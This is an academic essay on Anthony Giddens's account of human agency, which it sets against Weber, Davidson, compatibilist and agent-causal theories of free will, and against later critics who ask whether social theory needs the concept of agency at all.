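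The example helps with a difficulty in Weber's account, which did not distinguish the manufacturer's fear of bankruptcy from the threat that makes a man hand his wallet to a robber. For Giddens, the manufacturer and the robbed man are both agents, because both could have refused. A person can be an agent in this sense with very little of the freedom that Weber had in mind.

But the example doesn't support the claim about the future. The man in the office would leave if he chose to, while the other man wouldn't get down the stairs whatever he chose. They differ in what they could do, in Moore's everyday sense of "could", and they would still differ in a deterministic world. The example also leaves out an office worker who is so frightened of his employer that he can't bring himself to leave. He is physically able to leave but, like Lehrer's woman with the red sweets, unable to make the choice.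 Giddens doesn't say which of the two men this worker resembles.

The claim about the future has a weak and a strong reading, depending on what "independent of the agent" covers. If it covers only what is going on around the man in the hall, a determinist can agree that these events don't settle whether the light comes on, because that also depends on what the man does. On this weak reading, Giddens is denying only fatalism. But events before the man's birth are also independent of him, and according to determinism, they and the laws of nature together settle whether the light comes on. If the phrase covers those events too, agency is incompatible with determinism, and if determinism is true, nobody has ever done anything.

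The strong reading seems more natural, since Giddens says without qualification that the future is not predetermined. Yet none of his examples depends on it. A sociologist can tell the two men apart without knowing any physics, and would have no reason to stop if physicists established that determinism is true.

### Putting up an umbrella

To explain what causes action, Giddens first has to describe what goes on in a person who is acting. He distinguishes the reflexive monitoring of action from its rationalization and its motivation.

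In reflexive monitoring, agents continuously keep track of their own conduct and its setting. In *The Constitution of Society* (1984), Giddens adds that people monitor the conduct of others and expect others to monitor theirs. Someone walking along a crowded pavement slows down, steps aside and watches for traffic, usually while thinking about something else. Giddens says that people rarely have one clear end in mind that organises everything they do, though a player completely absorbed in a game does. He therefore prefers the adjectives "intentional" and "purposive" to the nouns "intention" and "purpose", because the nouns suggest a string of separate items.

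Giddens explains rationalization with Schutz's example of someone putting up an umbrella. "Putting up an umbrella" identifies the act, and the person's intention is to keep dry. For Giddens, the *reason* is the person's knowledge that holding something of that shape overhead stops the rain. A reason is a principle that explains why a certain means is the right one for a certain outcome. Rationalization is the agent's continuing grasp of such principles while acting, not the making of excuses afterwards. It also includes fitting purposes together. Keeping dry may be a means to looking respectable at a meeting, just as writing a sentence may be part of writing a book.

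Motivation refers to the wants that prompt action. These wants often have the names of emotions, such as fear, jealousy or vanity. If the person with the umbrella is vain about a new hat, vanity is the motive. Giddens separates wanting from intending because people intend to do many things they don't want to do, and want things they don't intend to pursue.

For Davidson, a primary reason consists of a want and a belief about how to satisfy it. Giddens separates the two, putting the belief under rationalization and the want under motivation. What Giddens calls a "reason" is close to what Weber called a rule of experience, the knowledge of what leads to what that lets an observer retrace someone's choice of means.

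By 1984 Giddens had concluded that much everyday conduct is not directly motivated. Motives supply general plans, and they bear directly on what people do mainly when something breaks the routine. If this is right, an explanation that names a want for each act will often name something that played no part at the time. Somebody who locks the front door every morning knows what locking it achieves, but may not feel any wish to keep burglars out on a particular morning. Davidson could answer that a standing want can cause an act without anybody feeling it, but that want would be present every morning and so would not distinguish one morning from another.

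Giddens also distinguishes what people can put into words from their "practical consciousness", which is what they know about how to go on in social life but can't state. English speakers, for example, follow rules of grammar that few of them could formulate. Most people can explain what they are doing if someone asks, but others ask only when the conduct is puzzling. Nobody asks a woman why she is putting salt on her dinner, though they would if she were using talcum powder. Giddens argues that the salting is still intentional, and that people don't ask about it because they already know the reason.

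People's own accounts of their purposes and reasons are therefore an investigator's most important evidence, though not always conclusive. They are much weaker evidence about motives, which may be unconscious. The reasons people give can also differ from the reasons they acted on. Davidson's man at the gym, who has two reasons for exercising but acts on only one, shows why this distinction needs explaining. Like Davidson, Giddens explains it causally, but he denies that the causes are of the kind most philosophers had assumed.

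### Causes without laws

Giddens thought that most contributors to the debate about whether reasons are causes had assumed Hume's view of causation, in which cause and effect are separate events that are regularly connected. Davidson fits this description only partly, because the strict law he required need not mention wants or actions.

Giddens had no room in his book for a full theory of causation, and said he would "dogmatically assert" the need for an account of agent causality. On such an account, causality consists in a necessary connection between cause and effect and in causal efficacy, the cause's power to bring the effect about. It does not presuppose laws of invariant connection. Giddens says that action is caused by the agent's reflexive monitoring of his or her intentions, in relation to both wants and the demands of the outer world. He considers this a good enough explanation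 of free conduct for his purposes. He sets freedom against event causality only, whereas Knies had set it against causality as such. In the social sciences, according to Giddens, "determinism" means any theory that reduces human action *solely* to event causality.

This is an odd use of the word. By Giddens's definition, Davidson's theory would be deterministic even if the laws of physics left many futures open, because all its causes are events and states. A historian's account that traced every detail of a politician's deliberations to her upbringing would not be deterministic, even if her upbringing had left her only one possible decision, as long as the deliberations helped cause that decision. Ten pages earlier, Giddens rejects determinism in the ordinary sense when he denies that the future is predetermined, but he doesn't connect the two senses.

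Giddens keeps one of Weber's two components of causality, effecting, which is the bond between a cause and what it brings about. He denies that causality also requires rules, the other component. An investigator may still need rules to support a causal claim. Weber, for example, had to rely on generalisations about how empires and priests behave to argue that the victory at Marathon mattered. Giddens can accept such generalisations as evidence for a causal claim, as long as nobody treats them as part of the claim's meaning.

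Eight years later, Giddens argued that social science will never have universal laws. The causal conditions behind any generalisation about human conduct depend partly on what people know or believe about their circumstances, and this can change when they learn the generalisation. Suppose economists discover that share prices usually rise in January. Investors who hear of it will buy in December, and the pattern will disappear. Giddens calls this two-way influence between social science and the people it studies the "double hermeneutic". Natural scientists don't face this problem, because things like electrons can't learn what physicists say about them.

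In *A causalidade na explicação sociológica e a teoria da estruturação*, a dissertation on causality in Giddens, Brito (2019) sees this as a middle way between two traditions. One models social research on the search for natural laws, and the other gives up causal explanation in favour of interpreting what conduct means. According to Brito, if action is a flow of causal interventions that we have to explain by people's reasons, its causality must differ from the kind scientists look for in nature, which usually involves invariant relations.

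The argument about investors shows that laws stated in terms of prices and months are fragile, but not that anything other than events caused the investors to buy in December. Learning about a pattern is also an event, so someone who believes only in event causality can add the investors' new belief to the list of causes. Nobody has a law for the number of splinters in Weber's rockfall either, so the lack of a law for a particular outcome is no sign of a special kind of cause.

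### Whether this is Taylor's agent causality

The note that Giddens attached to the passage cites neither Richard Taylor, whom philosophers associate with the phrase "agent causality", nor Charles Taylor. It refers to *The Explanation of Social Behaviour* (1972), by the philosopher of science Rom Harré and the psychologist Paul Secord. In the same chapter, Giddens credits the story of the prowler to Davidson's essay "Agency", but he doesn't reply to the essay's argument that agent causality explains nothing. The notes to his 1979 essay on agency and structure cite Richard Taylor's *Action and Purpose* as one of four examples of work on the philosophy of action, but don't cite Charles Taylor. These citations are weak evidence for calling Giddens a follower of either Taylor.

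Harré is a more likely source. He held that things have causal powers because of what they are, as an acid has the power to dissolve zinc, and that laws describe these powers rather than mere regularities. Talk of necessary connection and causal efficacy fits this view well. But the view is about causation in general. If an acid also exercises a power when it dissolves zinc, then causality without Humean regularities isn't unique to agents and can't by itself explain why a person is free and an acid isn't.

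The two theories also differ over what causes an action. Richard Taylor holds that the cause is the person, not the person's reasons. For Giddens, it is the person's reflexive monitoring, a process that continues over time, responds to wants and circumstances, and can lapse when the person is tired. Taylor and Davidson would both count causation by such a process as event causality. So despite its name, Giddens's theory looks like a version of the causal theory of action, with a more elaborate cause than one want and one belief.

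It may even improve on Davidson's version. When the climber's hand opens because the thought of letting go has unnerved him, his want and belief have caused the movement, but he isn't controlling it. If action requires continuous monitoring, and the monitoring has to be what moves the hand, we can explain why his letting go wasn't intentional. Later causal theorists made much the same repair by requiring that an intention continue to guide the movement.

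Giddens might object that monitoring is something people do, not an event that takes place in them. Davidson's dilemma about the queen would then apply to it. If monitoring is an action, some further monitoring must cause it, and so on without end. If it is not an action, something the agent doesn't do is supposed to explain everything the agent does. The word "reflexive" may suggest that monitoring also monitors itself, so that the regress never starts, and people do sometimes notice that their attention has wandered. But Taylor would still say that an account based on a process, even one that corrects itself, leaves out the person.

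If the necessary connection links a woman's monitoring to her putting up the umbrella, then once she had noticed the rain and weighed up what she wanted, she had to put it up. She could then have acted otherwise only if she could have monitored otherwise, and Giddens doesn't explain how she could. Chisholm would answer that she is an unmoved mover, but Giddens can't, because wants and circumstances do move the monitoring. He also doesn't make Anscombe's 1971 point that a cause may bring about its effect without making it inevitable.

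A compatibilist could easily account for this case. The woman habitually watches the weather, and if the rain had stopped, she would have noticed and left the umbrella closed. This kind of freedom matters in everyday life, and reflexive monitoring explains it well. However, the explanation doesn't need the strong reading of the open future, and the theory is more consistent without that reading.

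### Doing things without intending to

Giddens separated agency from intention more sharply than Weber or Davidson did. Weber counted behaviour as action if the person attached a meaning to it, though he was unsure whether habit qualified. Davidson counted behaviour as action only if it was intentional under at least one description. Giddens thought both criteria were too restrictive, for different reasons.

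Giddens argued, against Weber, that habitual conduct is fully purposive. He defined an act as intentional if the agent knows, or believes, that it will have a certain quality or outcome and uses this knowledge to bring it about. The agent doesn't have to be thinking of the outcome or be able to state the knowledge, and the belief may be false. A man who takes his usual road to work knows where it leads and uses that knowledge to get there, so he takes it intentionally, even if he remembers nothing of the journey. Much animal behaviour is also purposive by this definition, but conditioned reflexes are not. Giddens saw no point in extending the concept to every system that keeps itself in balance.

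Weber thought that ends and means explain an action best when the person has deliberated freely, and he had trouble classifying the man on his way to work. Giddens finds ends, means and technical knowledge in routine conduct as well, so the agent's reasons can explain it even without deliberation. But his account loses Weber's explanation of why a decision that someone has thought over for a week seems freer than a habit, because it treats both as monitored conduct in which the person could have done otherwise.

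In 1976 Giddens made two arguments against defining action in terms of intention. First, to intend is always to intend to *do* something, so the concept of intention presupposes that of action. Second, people do many things unintentionally. A man who saws through a plank without knowing that it belongs to Smith, for example, saws Smith's plank unintentionally. Only a few acts, such as suicide, require the agent to intend them.

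The plank example is Anscombe's, and it is consistent with Davidson's account, since the man was intentionally sawing *a* plank. Giddens therefore went further in 1984 and rejected the requirement that an action be intentional under some description. He imagines that A, as a practical joke, puts a cup of coffee on its saucer at such an angle that whoever picks it up will probably spill it. B picks it up and spills it. A intended the coffee to spill and helped to bring this about, but it was B who spilled it, without intending to.

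The story shows that intending an outcome and contributing to it are not enough to make it one's own doing. It doesn't refute Davidson, because B picked up the cup intentionally, and on Davidson's view the picking up and the spilling are one action. To refute him, Giddens needs a case of someone doing something that is not intentional under any description. Absent-mindedly drumming one's fingers might be one, or forgetting to turn off the gas. In both cases the person could have acted differently, which is the test Giddens proposes instead.

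But the test also counts a yawn as action, at least for people who can stifle yawns. Most people would hesitate to call an ordinary yawn something a person does in the sense that matters to sociology. Giddens could exclude it by requiring that the agent's monitoring control the behaviour, but he ruled this out when he said that philosophers who insist on intention mistake the monitoring of an action for one of its defining properties. That remark also fits badly with his 1976 claim that monitoring is what causes action.

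### The power to make a difference

Giddens defines agency as people's capability of doing things, rather than their intentions in doing them. He ties this capability to power, citing the *Oxford English Dictionary*, which defines an agent as one who "exerts power or produces an effect". Someone is the agent of an event if they could have acted differently at any phase of the conduct, and if what happened would not have happened without their intervention. For Giddens, people can act otherwise if they have the power to affect how something turns out, either by stepping in or by holding back. A person who loses all capability to "make a difference" is no longer an agent.

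This definition repeats the claim that the agent could have acted otherwise but omits the claim that the future isn't predetermined, so a compatibilist can accept it unchanged. Agency then implies free will only if "free will" means the ability to do otherwise, whatever that ability turns out to require.

Taken literally, "at any phase" is too strong. A diver can't call off her dive in mid-air, but the dive is still something she does. It seems enough that she could have stayed on the board.

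The requirement about what would have happened also has to apply to the particular act, because something very similar might have happened without the agent. Meyer thought that the street fighting in Berlin in March 1848 would have broken out even without the two shots that set it off. If he was right, whoever fired them made little difference to the history of the revolution, but still fired them. Frankfurt's Jones is in a similar position, since Black would have made sure that the candidate got the vote anyway. The shots and the vote count as actions only if the requirement is that *this* shot and *this* decision would not have occurred without the agent.

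The same requirement is also too broad. Giddens extends the story of the light switch: the prowler flees, a policeman catches him, and he spends a year in prison. None of this would have happened when and where it did if the man had left the switch alone. Giddens nevertheless says that the man turned on the light and probably also alerted the prowler, but did not get him arrested or imprisoned, because those results depended on too many other things. He suggests that we ordinarily count as someone's doing what lies more or less within that person's control. This sets an imprecise limit on the "accordion effect". In 1976 he had remarked only that philosophers seemed to stop the chain at an arbitrary point.

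"Power" here means the capacity to change something, which everyone who acts has, and not power over other people. Giddens uses the idea to return to people who say they have no choice. An employee who does as she is told because she needs the wages is acting, whereas someone who blinks when an object comes near his eye is reacting. Sociologists who treat the pressure on her as a force of nature have overlooked this difference. He adds that subordinates always have some resources with which to influence those above them; for example, a clerk who can't refuse an order can often carry it out slowly.

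If agency doesn't depend on intention, much of what people bring about will be something that nobody meant to happen, and Giddens thought that explaining such results was a central task of social science. In some cases, researchers follow the consequences of a single event by asking what would have happened without it. His example is Weber on Marathon. (He also credits Weber with a discussion of the shot that killed Archduke Franz Ferdinand at Sarajevo. That can't come from the essay on Meyer, which appeared eight years before the assassination.)

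In other cases, a pattern arises from many people's separate acts. Giddens describes a chessboard on which someone has scattered 5-pence and 10-pence pieces at random, like two ethnic groups in a city. Neither group is hostile to the other, but nobody wants to be in a local minority, so each piece moves until at least half of its neighbours are of its own kind. The result is extreme segregation, which Giddens calls "everyone's doing and no one's". Each household's reasons explain its own move, and the moves together explain the pattern, but looking for a reason behind the pattern itself would be a mistake.

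Finally, unintended consequences can keep an institution going. People who speak correct English do so intentionally, but they also help to preserve the language, which they hardly ever intend. The American sociologist Robert Merton had described such effects as hidden functions. A ceremony that looks irrational, for example, may bring the scattered members of a group together and strengthen their sense of belonging. Giddens agreed that ceremonies can have this effect but denied that it explains why people hold them. Unlike a person, a group has no wants that could move it to act. Its need for a ceremony leads to one only if its members recognise the need and act on it, or if something else gives them a reason to keep turning up.

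## Objections to Giddens from social theorists since 1982

Giddens held that an employee who obeys because she needs the wages is an agent, since she could refuse. Other social theorists have asked what calling her an agent adds to an explanation of her conduct. Suppose a fish cannery is the only employer in a small town, and a woman with two children, no savings and no car takes a job there. We can explain this by saying that she needed money and there was no other work. It isn't obvious what we learn from adding that she could have turned the job down.

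### The only job in town

The British sociologist John B. Thompson raised this difficulty in *Social Theory of Modern Societies* (1989), a volume of essays on Giddens he edited with David Held. Giddens had described social constraint as a limit on the range of options open to a person. Thompson objected that this range can shrink to a single feasible option. The woman could still refuse, in the sense that nobody is physically forcing her to work in the cannery. But if that is enough to make her an agent, then nearly everyone who is awake and able to move is an agent in every situation. She is then an agent only in an empty sense, because the word no longer distinguishes a woman with one job offer from a woman with ten.

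Giddens replied in the same volume and kept his definition. His 1984 account of constraint already contained an answer. On that account, as Blunden (2016) explains in *Anthony Giddens on Structuration*, people's conduct looks inevitable when they have few options and we assume they act rationally. The appearance of inevitability therefore depends on their having good reasons for what they do. The cannery job is the only feasible option for someone who wants to feed her children and stay in the town, but a neighbour who cares about neither can sleep on a friend's floor in the city.

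Giddens is right that "there was no other work" explains why the woman took the job only once we add what she wanted. This shows that her reasons matter, as Weber and Davidson would agree, but not that she could have refused. If she had been so frightened for her children that she couldn't refuse, we would explain her taking the job in nearly the same way.

The answer also relies on motives, although Giddens had written that much everyday conduct is not directly motivated. Blunden, who draws on the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky, considers this claim a grave error because it leaves unexplained how people form routines and why they change them. He divides a routine into actions, each with its own goal, and looks for the motive in the larger activity they are part of. A wage earner's main activity may be raising a family, with the job as a means to it. Whether or not the woman could have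 stayed in bed, that motive would explain why she took the job and why she is still clocking in two years later, even if she seldom thinks about it on the way to work.

### How much freedom, and when

The British sociologist Margaret Archer had found a related problem in 1982. By Giddens's definition, almost everyone could have acted otherwise almost all the time, so we can't use the definition to compare how much freedom people have. Archer wanted a theory that would specify when there will be "more voluntarism" and when "more determinism".

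In Giddens's theory, social structure consists of rules and resources that people draw on and thereby keep in existence, as speakers do with a language. Archer objected that this ties agency and structure together so closely that nobody can study how one affects the other. Archer (1995) proposed to examine the interplay between them instead. Suppose a woman takes a job at a cannery in a town with no bus to the next one. She helps to keep the cannery going, but she didn't create the situation in which she took the job, because the cannery, its owners and the lack of a bus were there before she looked for work. A researcher who separates agency from structure can ask how many options that situation left her, what she would have had to give up for each, and what difference a bus would have made.

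These questions are more useful than asking whether she could have refused, because their answers come in degrees. They concern how much room people's circumstances leave them, which differs between the city and the town. Determinism in the philosophers' sense is a separate issue, because if it is true, it is true in a city with a thousand employers too.

*Autonomous Agency in Anti-Dualistic Social Ontologies* (Piiroinen 2023) reports that critics have attacked Giddens from opposite sides. Archer argues that agency cannot be real in his theory. Anthony King, who agrees with Giddens that agency and structure are inseparable, argues that Giddens gives agents so much freedom that he separates the two after all. Both objections have some support in the text, since Giddens held that people depend on social rules and resources for much of what they can do, and also that they could have acted differently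 at any point. Piiroinen thinks the problem is an incompatibilist idea of agency, which fits badly with a theory that makes people so thoroughly social.

### The red herring

Steven Loyal and Barry Barnes drew a more radical conclusion in *"Agency" as a Red Herring in Social Theory* (2001). They argued that the concept has no use in explaining social action. Applied to the cannery, their argument goes roughly like this:

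1. If "could have acted otherwise" is to help explain what people do, researchers need a way to tell the actions that could have been otherwise from those that could not.
2. Researchers can observe what the woman did, but not the alternative, because it didn't happen.
3. Looking at other people doesn't help. If some of her neighbours turn the job down, a determinist will say that something about them or their circumstances was different. If none of them does, a believer in free choice will say that they all chose alike.
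4. Asking her doesn't help either, because she might feel that she had a choice even if earlier events had made her decision inevitable.
5. Every observation therefore fits both descriptions, and adding that she could have acted otherwise explains nothing.

This is not an argument for determinism, since step 5 applies equally to the claim that she could *not* have acted otherwise. Piiroinen also cites Loyal and Barnes's observation that very few social scientists have ever thought social causes completely determine conduct. If so, theorists who insist on agency have been defending it against a position that hardly anyone holds.

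People nevertheless talk about choice all the time. Loyal and Barnes argue that people do this to hold each other responsible, an idea Barnes had already developed in his book *Understanding agency* (2000). Suppose the woman complains about the night shifts and her sister tells her that nobody forced her to take the job. The sister is telling her to put up with the shifts or do something about them, and hasn't discovered anything about what caused the decision. If the woman answers that she had no choice, she is asking her sister not to blame her.

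According to Barnes, such exchanges have an effect because people care what others think of them and adjust their conduct accordingly. Holding someone responsible therefore requires that other people can influence her, so responsibility doesn't depend on freedom from outside causes. He could explain the woman's decision to take the job partly by what her family and neighbours expect of a mother with no money. A sociologist can also find out by observation when people in the town accept "I had no choice" as an excuse.

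Others have objected to both sides of the contrast between the individual and society. Martin and Denis's *Human agents and social structures* (2013) collects work by contributors who hold that "society", understood as an entity, and the freely acting "individual" are both theoretical fictions. Researchers with this view would presumably examine how the hiring came about through what the woman, the foreman and the other applicants said and did, without first dividing it into her choice and social pressure.

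### Testing the argument on the two men indoors

Giddens's examples seem to refute Loyal and Barnes. One man stays in his office because of his job, and another stays at home because he has two broken legs. If each building caught fire, only the first man would walk out, so observation can distinguish someone who could have left from someone who could not.

Loyal and Barnes can reply that a fire changes the circumstances, so it shows only what the office worker does when his life is in danger. Giddens claimed that the worker could have left on that quiet afternoon, with the same employer and the same worries about money. Nobody can test that claim, because the afternoon can't be repeated.

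The reply works if "could have acted otherwise" means that the man might have left even if everything up to that moment had been exactly the same. It doesn't work for Moore's everyday sense of "could", which the fire does test. The everyday sense also helps explain action. If an extra day's holiday would get one man out of doors but no inducement would get the other down the stairs, we know that the first stays in because of his job and the second because of his injury.

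But once we know what would have changed each man's conduct, saying that one of them could have left only summarises this and leaves out details an explanation needs. In the woman's case, we want to know whether she would have refused if the bus had still been running, or if her mother had lent her the rent. Weber asked this kind of question about the battle of Marathon. The evidence is better in the woman's case, because researchers can compare her with neighbours who had a car or some savings.

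### The policemen who could refuse

In *Free will, determinism and the "problem" of structure and agency* (2018), the philosopher Nigel Pleasants argues that social theorists have confused two questions. The metaphysical question is whether a person with exactly the same past could have done something else. The empirical question is how far social conditions stop people from thinking about what to do, or make it hard for them to do what they prefer. Pleasants thinks that social scientists need to answer only the empirical question.

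Pleasants traces the confusion to a formula that theorists have copied from one another. Giddens wrote in 1976 that "could have acted otherwise" is analytic to the concept of agency, meaning true by definition. Roy Bhaskar, the British philosopher who founded the school of critical realism, said the same of the concept of action, and Peter Manicas repeated Bhaskar's sentence with "done" in place of "acted". Pleasants denies that the formula is true by definition, and cites Frankfurt's case against it. He adds that a compatibilist could accept the formula, but is sure that these writers meant it in the libertarian sense, in which more than one act is possible given the same past.

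Pleasants illustrates the empirical question with a dispute about the Holocaust. The 500 men of Reserve Police Battalion 101 shot 38,000 Jews and sent another 45,000 to the Treblinka death camp over sixteen months in Poland in 1942 and 1943. They were ordinary Germans, and their commanding officer told them they could decline to take part without punishment. The historian Christopher Browning estimates that 10 to 20 per cent did decline. He thinks most of the others did not want to kill Jews but gave in to pressure to obey and conform. The political scientist Daniel Goldhagen thinks they killed willingly because they believed, like most Germans of the time, that Jews were a mortal threat.

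Both explanations are causal, although the dispute looks like one between structure and agency. Browning implies that most of the men would not have taken part without the pressure, and Goldhagen implies that the pressure would not have been enough without their beliefs. To decide between them, we need to know what the men thought their alternatives were and what they would have suffered for refusing, what they believed about their victims, and how strongly such pressure affects people. Pleasants leaves the dispute open, but he seems right that determinism is irrelevant to it. The minority who refused are not evidence against determinism, because something in their character or experience may have led them to refuse.

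Browning and Goldhagen agree that, in the everyday sense, the men could have refused. This rules out the explanation that they killed under threat of punishment, but it does not settle whether they killed from conviction or conformity.

The terms "structure" and "agency" don't describe the remaining disagreement very well either. Pleasants says that if the men held the beliefs Goldhagen attributes to them, the prime mover was their own autonomous agency. But on Goldhagen's account, they acquired those beliefs from their society. Both explanations involve social causes, which acted either through convictions the men brought to Poland or through pressure they met there.

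Pleasants also rejects Giddens's contrast between social constraints and forces of nature. Giddens wrote that an earthquake affects people whatever their motives, while social structure affects them only through their motives and reasons. Pleasants replies that a system of penal rules restricts people regardless of what they think about it. The cannery town suggests that each is partly right, because the lack of other jobs doesn't depend on what the woman wants, but her response to it largely does.

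Pleasants would explain her decision by starting with the alternatives that occurred to her. He argues that people can't choose their beliefs as they choose their actions. The woman can't simply decide to believe that there is work in the next town, just as nobody can decide to believe that the number of cats in the world is even. Most of the beliefs and wants from which she deliberates come from her circumstances, and social scientists can investigate how. Pleasants therefore has little use for agent causality in social science. If the woman originates her decision and nothing causes her to, we can't say why she made this decision rather than another, or how the town influenced it. He counts Giddens among those who believe in agent causality but never defended it, although Giddens's reflexive monitoring is much closer to the kind of cause Pleasants prefers.

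### Defences of agency since 2020

Loyal and Barnes argue that social theory can do without agency. Piiroinen disagrees, but he accepts their point that nobody acts independently of society. He describes a boy who joins a street gang at thirteen and, at eighteen, after years of conditioning and perhaps under severe pressure from the group, kills a member of a rival gang. We may feel both that the boy is a victim and that he made a terrible choice. Piiroinen wants an idea of agency that allows both judgements.

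He thinks that prediction troubles many social theorists more than determinism does. If a sociologist can use people's neighbourhood and schooling to predict what they will probably do, it can seem that they aren't really doing it themselves. On this view, people lose their autonomy once outside causes influence them too much, even if those causes never make an action certain. Sceptics about free will think that an ordinary upbringing already has too much influence, while libertarians set the limit far higher.

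Piiroinen argues that a compatibilist needn't set such a limit, because only some kinds of cause reduce autonomy. Coercion, brainwashing, advanced Alzheimer's disease and some mental illnesses do, but social influence in general does not, however predictable it makes people. Following the American philosopher Daniel Dennett, Piiroinen understands intentions as descriptions that observers use to explain and predict behaviour. Even if an economist had predicted with near certainty that the woman would take the job, she would still be an agent, because she formed an intention and acted on it.

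Weber also held that predictable conduct can be free. Piiroinen's version avoids Thompson's objection because it doesn't make agency depend on the number of options, but it again raises the problem of Weber's manufacturer. If coercion reduces autonomy, we have to decide whether an employer who offers a poor woman the only job in town is coercing her, and we can't decide that from the fact that she acted on an intention.

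The argument over whether sociologists need the word "agency" resumed in *The Future of Agency*, a collection that Harry Dahms edited in 2025. Axel van den Berg and Emre Amasyalı contributed one chapter on the reasons sociologists give for using the concept and another on how they use it in published work. They conclude that it adds little to sociological understanding. Steven Hitlin (2025), in *Curiously Footnoted Conceptualizations of Agency*, replies that they have neglected sociological social psychology, which can make the concept more precise if researchers treat it as a matter of probabilities. For instance, researchers could ask women in the cannery town how much control they think they have over their lives, and see whether those who report more control are more likely to move away. A positive result would help to explain who leaves. But the explanation would cite a belief, which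 is an event cause like any other, and it would not show whether the women who stayed could have left.

John Levi Martin (2025), in *Agency Between Freedom/Action and Determinism/Structure*, finds van den Berg and Amasyalı's case persuasive but not yet definitive. He objects that they treat the opposite notion, explanatory determinism, as secure, when it is just as paradoxical and each notion requires the other. Loyal and Barnes's argument supports this objection, because a sociologist who says that the town's economy left the woman no alternative has, strictly speaking, no more evidence than Giddens had for saying that she could have refused.

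## Agent causation defended and tested since 1990

Pleasants objected that if a person originates a decision and nothing causes her to, we can't say why she made that decision rather than another. Since about 1990, several philosophers have tried to answer this objection while still treating the person as a cause. They started from a gap in the event-causal account that even some of its supporters admit.

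### The disappearing agent

In "What Happens When Someone Acts?" (1992), the American philosopher David Velleman complained that nobody *does* anything in the standard account of action, in which a want and a belief cause an intention and the intention causes a bodily movement. He described the problem as that "of finding an agent at work amid the workings of the mind", a phrase Hornsby quotes in *Agency and Alienation*.

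Velleman imagines meeting an old friend to settle a small disagreement. The friend's remarks provoke him, he raises his voice, and they part in anger. Afterwards he realises that his grievances had grown over several weeks into a resolution to end the friendship, and that this resolution made him say such hurtful things. His wants caused an intention, and the intention caused his words. Yet he may feel that his resentment was speaking, not him.

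An event-causal theorist can reply that the resentment was the man's own, so he hasn't disappeared. A man likewise digests his lunch, even though his stomach does the digesting. But digesting is not acting in the sense that interests Velleman, so the theorist still has to explain how the two differ.

Velleman tried to explain the agent's role in action by adding another mental state. He argued that when people weigh their motives, a desire to act in accordance with reasons reinforces the motive that has the stronger reasons behind it. If that desire adds its force to a motive, the person acts in the full sense. The desire played no part in his example of a quarrel driven by resentment. However, someone can feel as detached from the desire to be reasonable as from resentment, perhaps after years of talking himself out of everything he enjoyed.

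In *A Non-Causal Account of Agential Control*, Baril (2020) argues that neither event causality nor agent causality solves the problem. He develops Frankfurt's work on desires about our own desires, and proposes that agents control the behaviour they are disposed to endorse. The man in the quarrel might well disown his words once he understood where they came from. But people can also be glad of things they didn't do, such as a well-timed sneeze, so this kind of account has to explain why endorsing a sneeze doesn't amount to controlling it.

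### O'Connor's causal powers

Timothy O'Connor argues that people have a causal role that no mental state could fill. In *Agent causation* (1995), he defends the common-sense view that people are fundamental causes, though he prefers the phrase "not wholly moved movers" to Chisholm's "unmoved movers". He rejects Hume's idea that causation is only regularity, and holds that to cause something is to produce it, which events and agents do in different ways.

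An acid's structure gives it the power to dissolve zinc, and this power operates automatically. According to O'Connor, a person's makeup also gives them causal powers, but one of these does not operate automatically. The person's circumstances and motives make several choices available, and the person brings one of them about. The person causes an intention, and the action is the causing of that intention. Nothing causes the person to cause it. O'Connor thinks this power could emerge from matter organised in the right way, so his account doesn't require an immaterial soul.

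Van Inwagen later used Alice as an example of someone choosing between lying and telling the truth. Suppose she has lost money that her sister lent her, and her sister asks about it. Alice wants to be honest, but she also wants to avoid a quarrel. On O'Connor's account, she tells the truth for the sake of honesty if she wanted to be honest beforehand, caused her own intention to tell the truth, and, while speaking, still has that desire and intends her words to satisfy it. The desire need not cause her to speak.

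This is a better answer to Davidson than Richard Taylor gave. Davidson asked, of a man who has two reasons for exercising, what makes one of them the reason he acts on. O'Connor can say that it depends on what the man intends to achieve by exercising. Davidson's poisoner remains a problem, since she sincerely intends to spare Charles pain, but her wish to be rid of him may be what moves her. In later work O'Connor gave reasons more influence, holding that they make an agent more or less likely to cause a particular intention, though the agent still causes it.

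### Clarke's combined account

In 1993 Randolph Clarke proposed that Alice and her reasons both cause her decision. Her wish to be honest causes her to decide to tell the truth, without making that decision inevitable. Clarke supposed that, by a law of nature, her reasons cause a decision only if she causes it too. He could then agree with Davidson that people's reasons cause what they do, and with Chisholm that the person is also a cause.

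A twin of Alice's in a world without agent causality could have the same reasons, and they could give her the same chance of telling the truth. Clarke would say that Alice herself determines which of the open possibilities comes about, whereas only events in the twin do so. But no observer could tell the two women apart, and a biographer would explain their decisions in the same words. If Clarke is right, agent causality may matter to whether Alice deserves praise, but it doesn't help explain what she did. In a 2003 book, Clarke defended the combined account as the best of its kind, but concluded that there is on balance more reason to think that persons, as distinct from events, cannot be causes.

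Martinez (2024), in *Rethinking Agent Causation*, argues that the choice between agent and event causality is less stark than it looks. He thinks free will is compatible with either, because event causality can accommodate much of what believers in agent causality wanted. Many philosophers take an event to be a thing's having some property at a time. If so, the event that causes Alice's decision includes Alice, and it is less obvious that event causality leaves her out. Martinez also concludes that the most plausible agent-causal account treats acting on a reason as a basic relation that we can't explain further. Davidson would say that this leaves his question unanswered.

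### Causing without special metaphysics

Maria Alvarez and John Hyman kept agent causality but dropped the idea that it is a special kind of causation. In *Agents and Their Actions*, they pose a dilemma much like Davidson's, about whether causing an action would be a further action. They conclude from it only that the traditional theory is wrong that agents cause their actions. In their view, agents instead cause the results of their actions.

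It is easy to make the mistake of thinking that an agent causes his actions, because "movement" is ambiguous. When a man moves his finger, he causes an event, the finger's moving. His action is his moving the finger, and it consists in causing that event. Someone who calls both "a movement of his finger" can wrongly infer that the man causes his action from the fact that he causes the finger to move. Alvarez and Hyman find this confusion in Richard Taylor and apparently in Chisholm.

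Davidson thought that "John killed Jim" is short for a statement about what John's act caused. Alvarez and Hyman counter that "John's act caused Jim's death" may instead be short for saying that John killed Jim by doing something, such as putting poison in a grapefruit.

In their view, calling something a "cause" means that the effect derives from it, whether it is a person or an event. Beavers are agents when they build dams, and oxygen is an agent when it rusts iron. This removes the mystery from agent causality, along with any connection to free will, since oxygen can't refrain from rusting iron. Someone who accepts this account can agree that to act is to be a cause and still deny that whoever acts could have acted otherwise.

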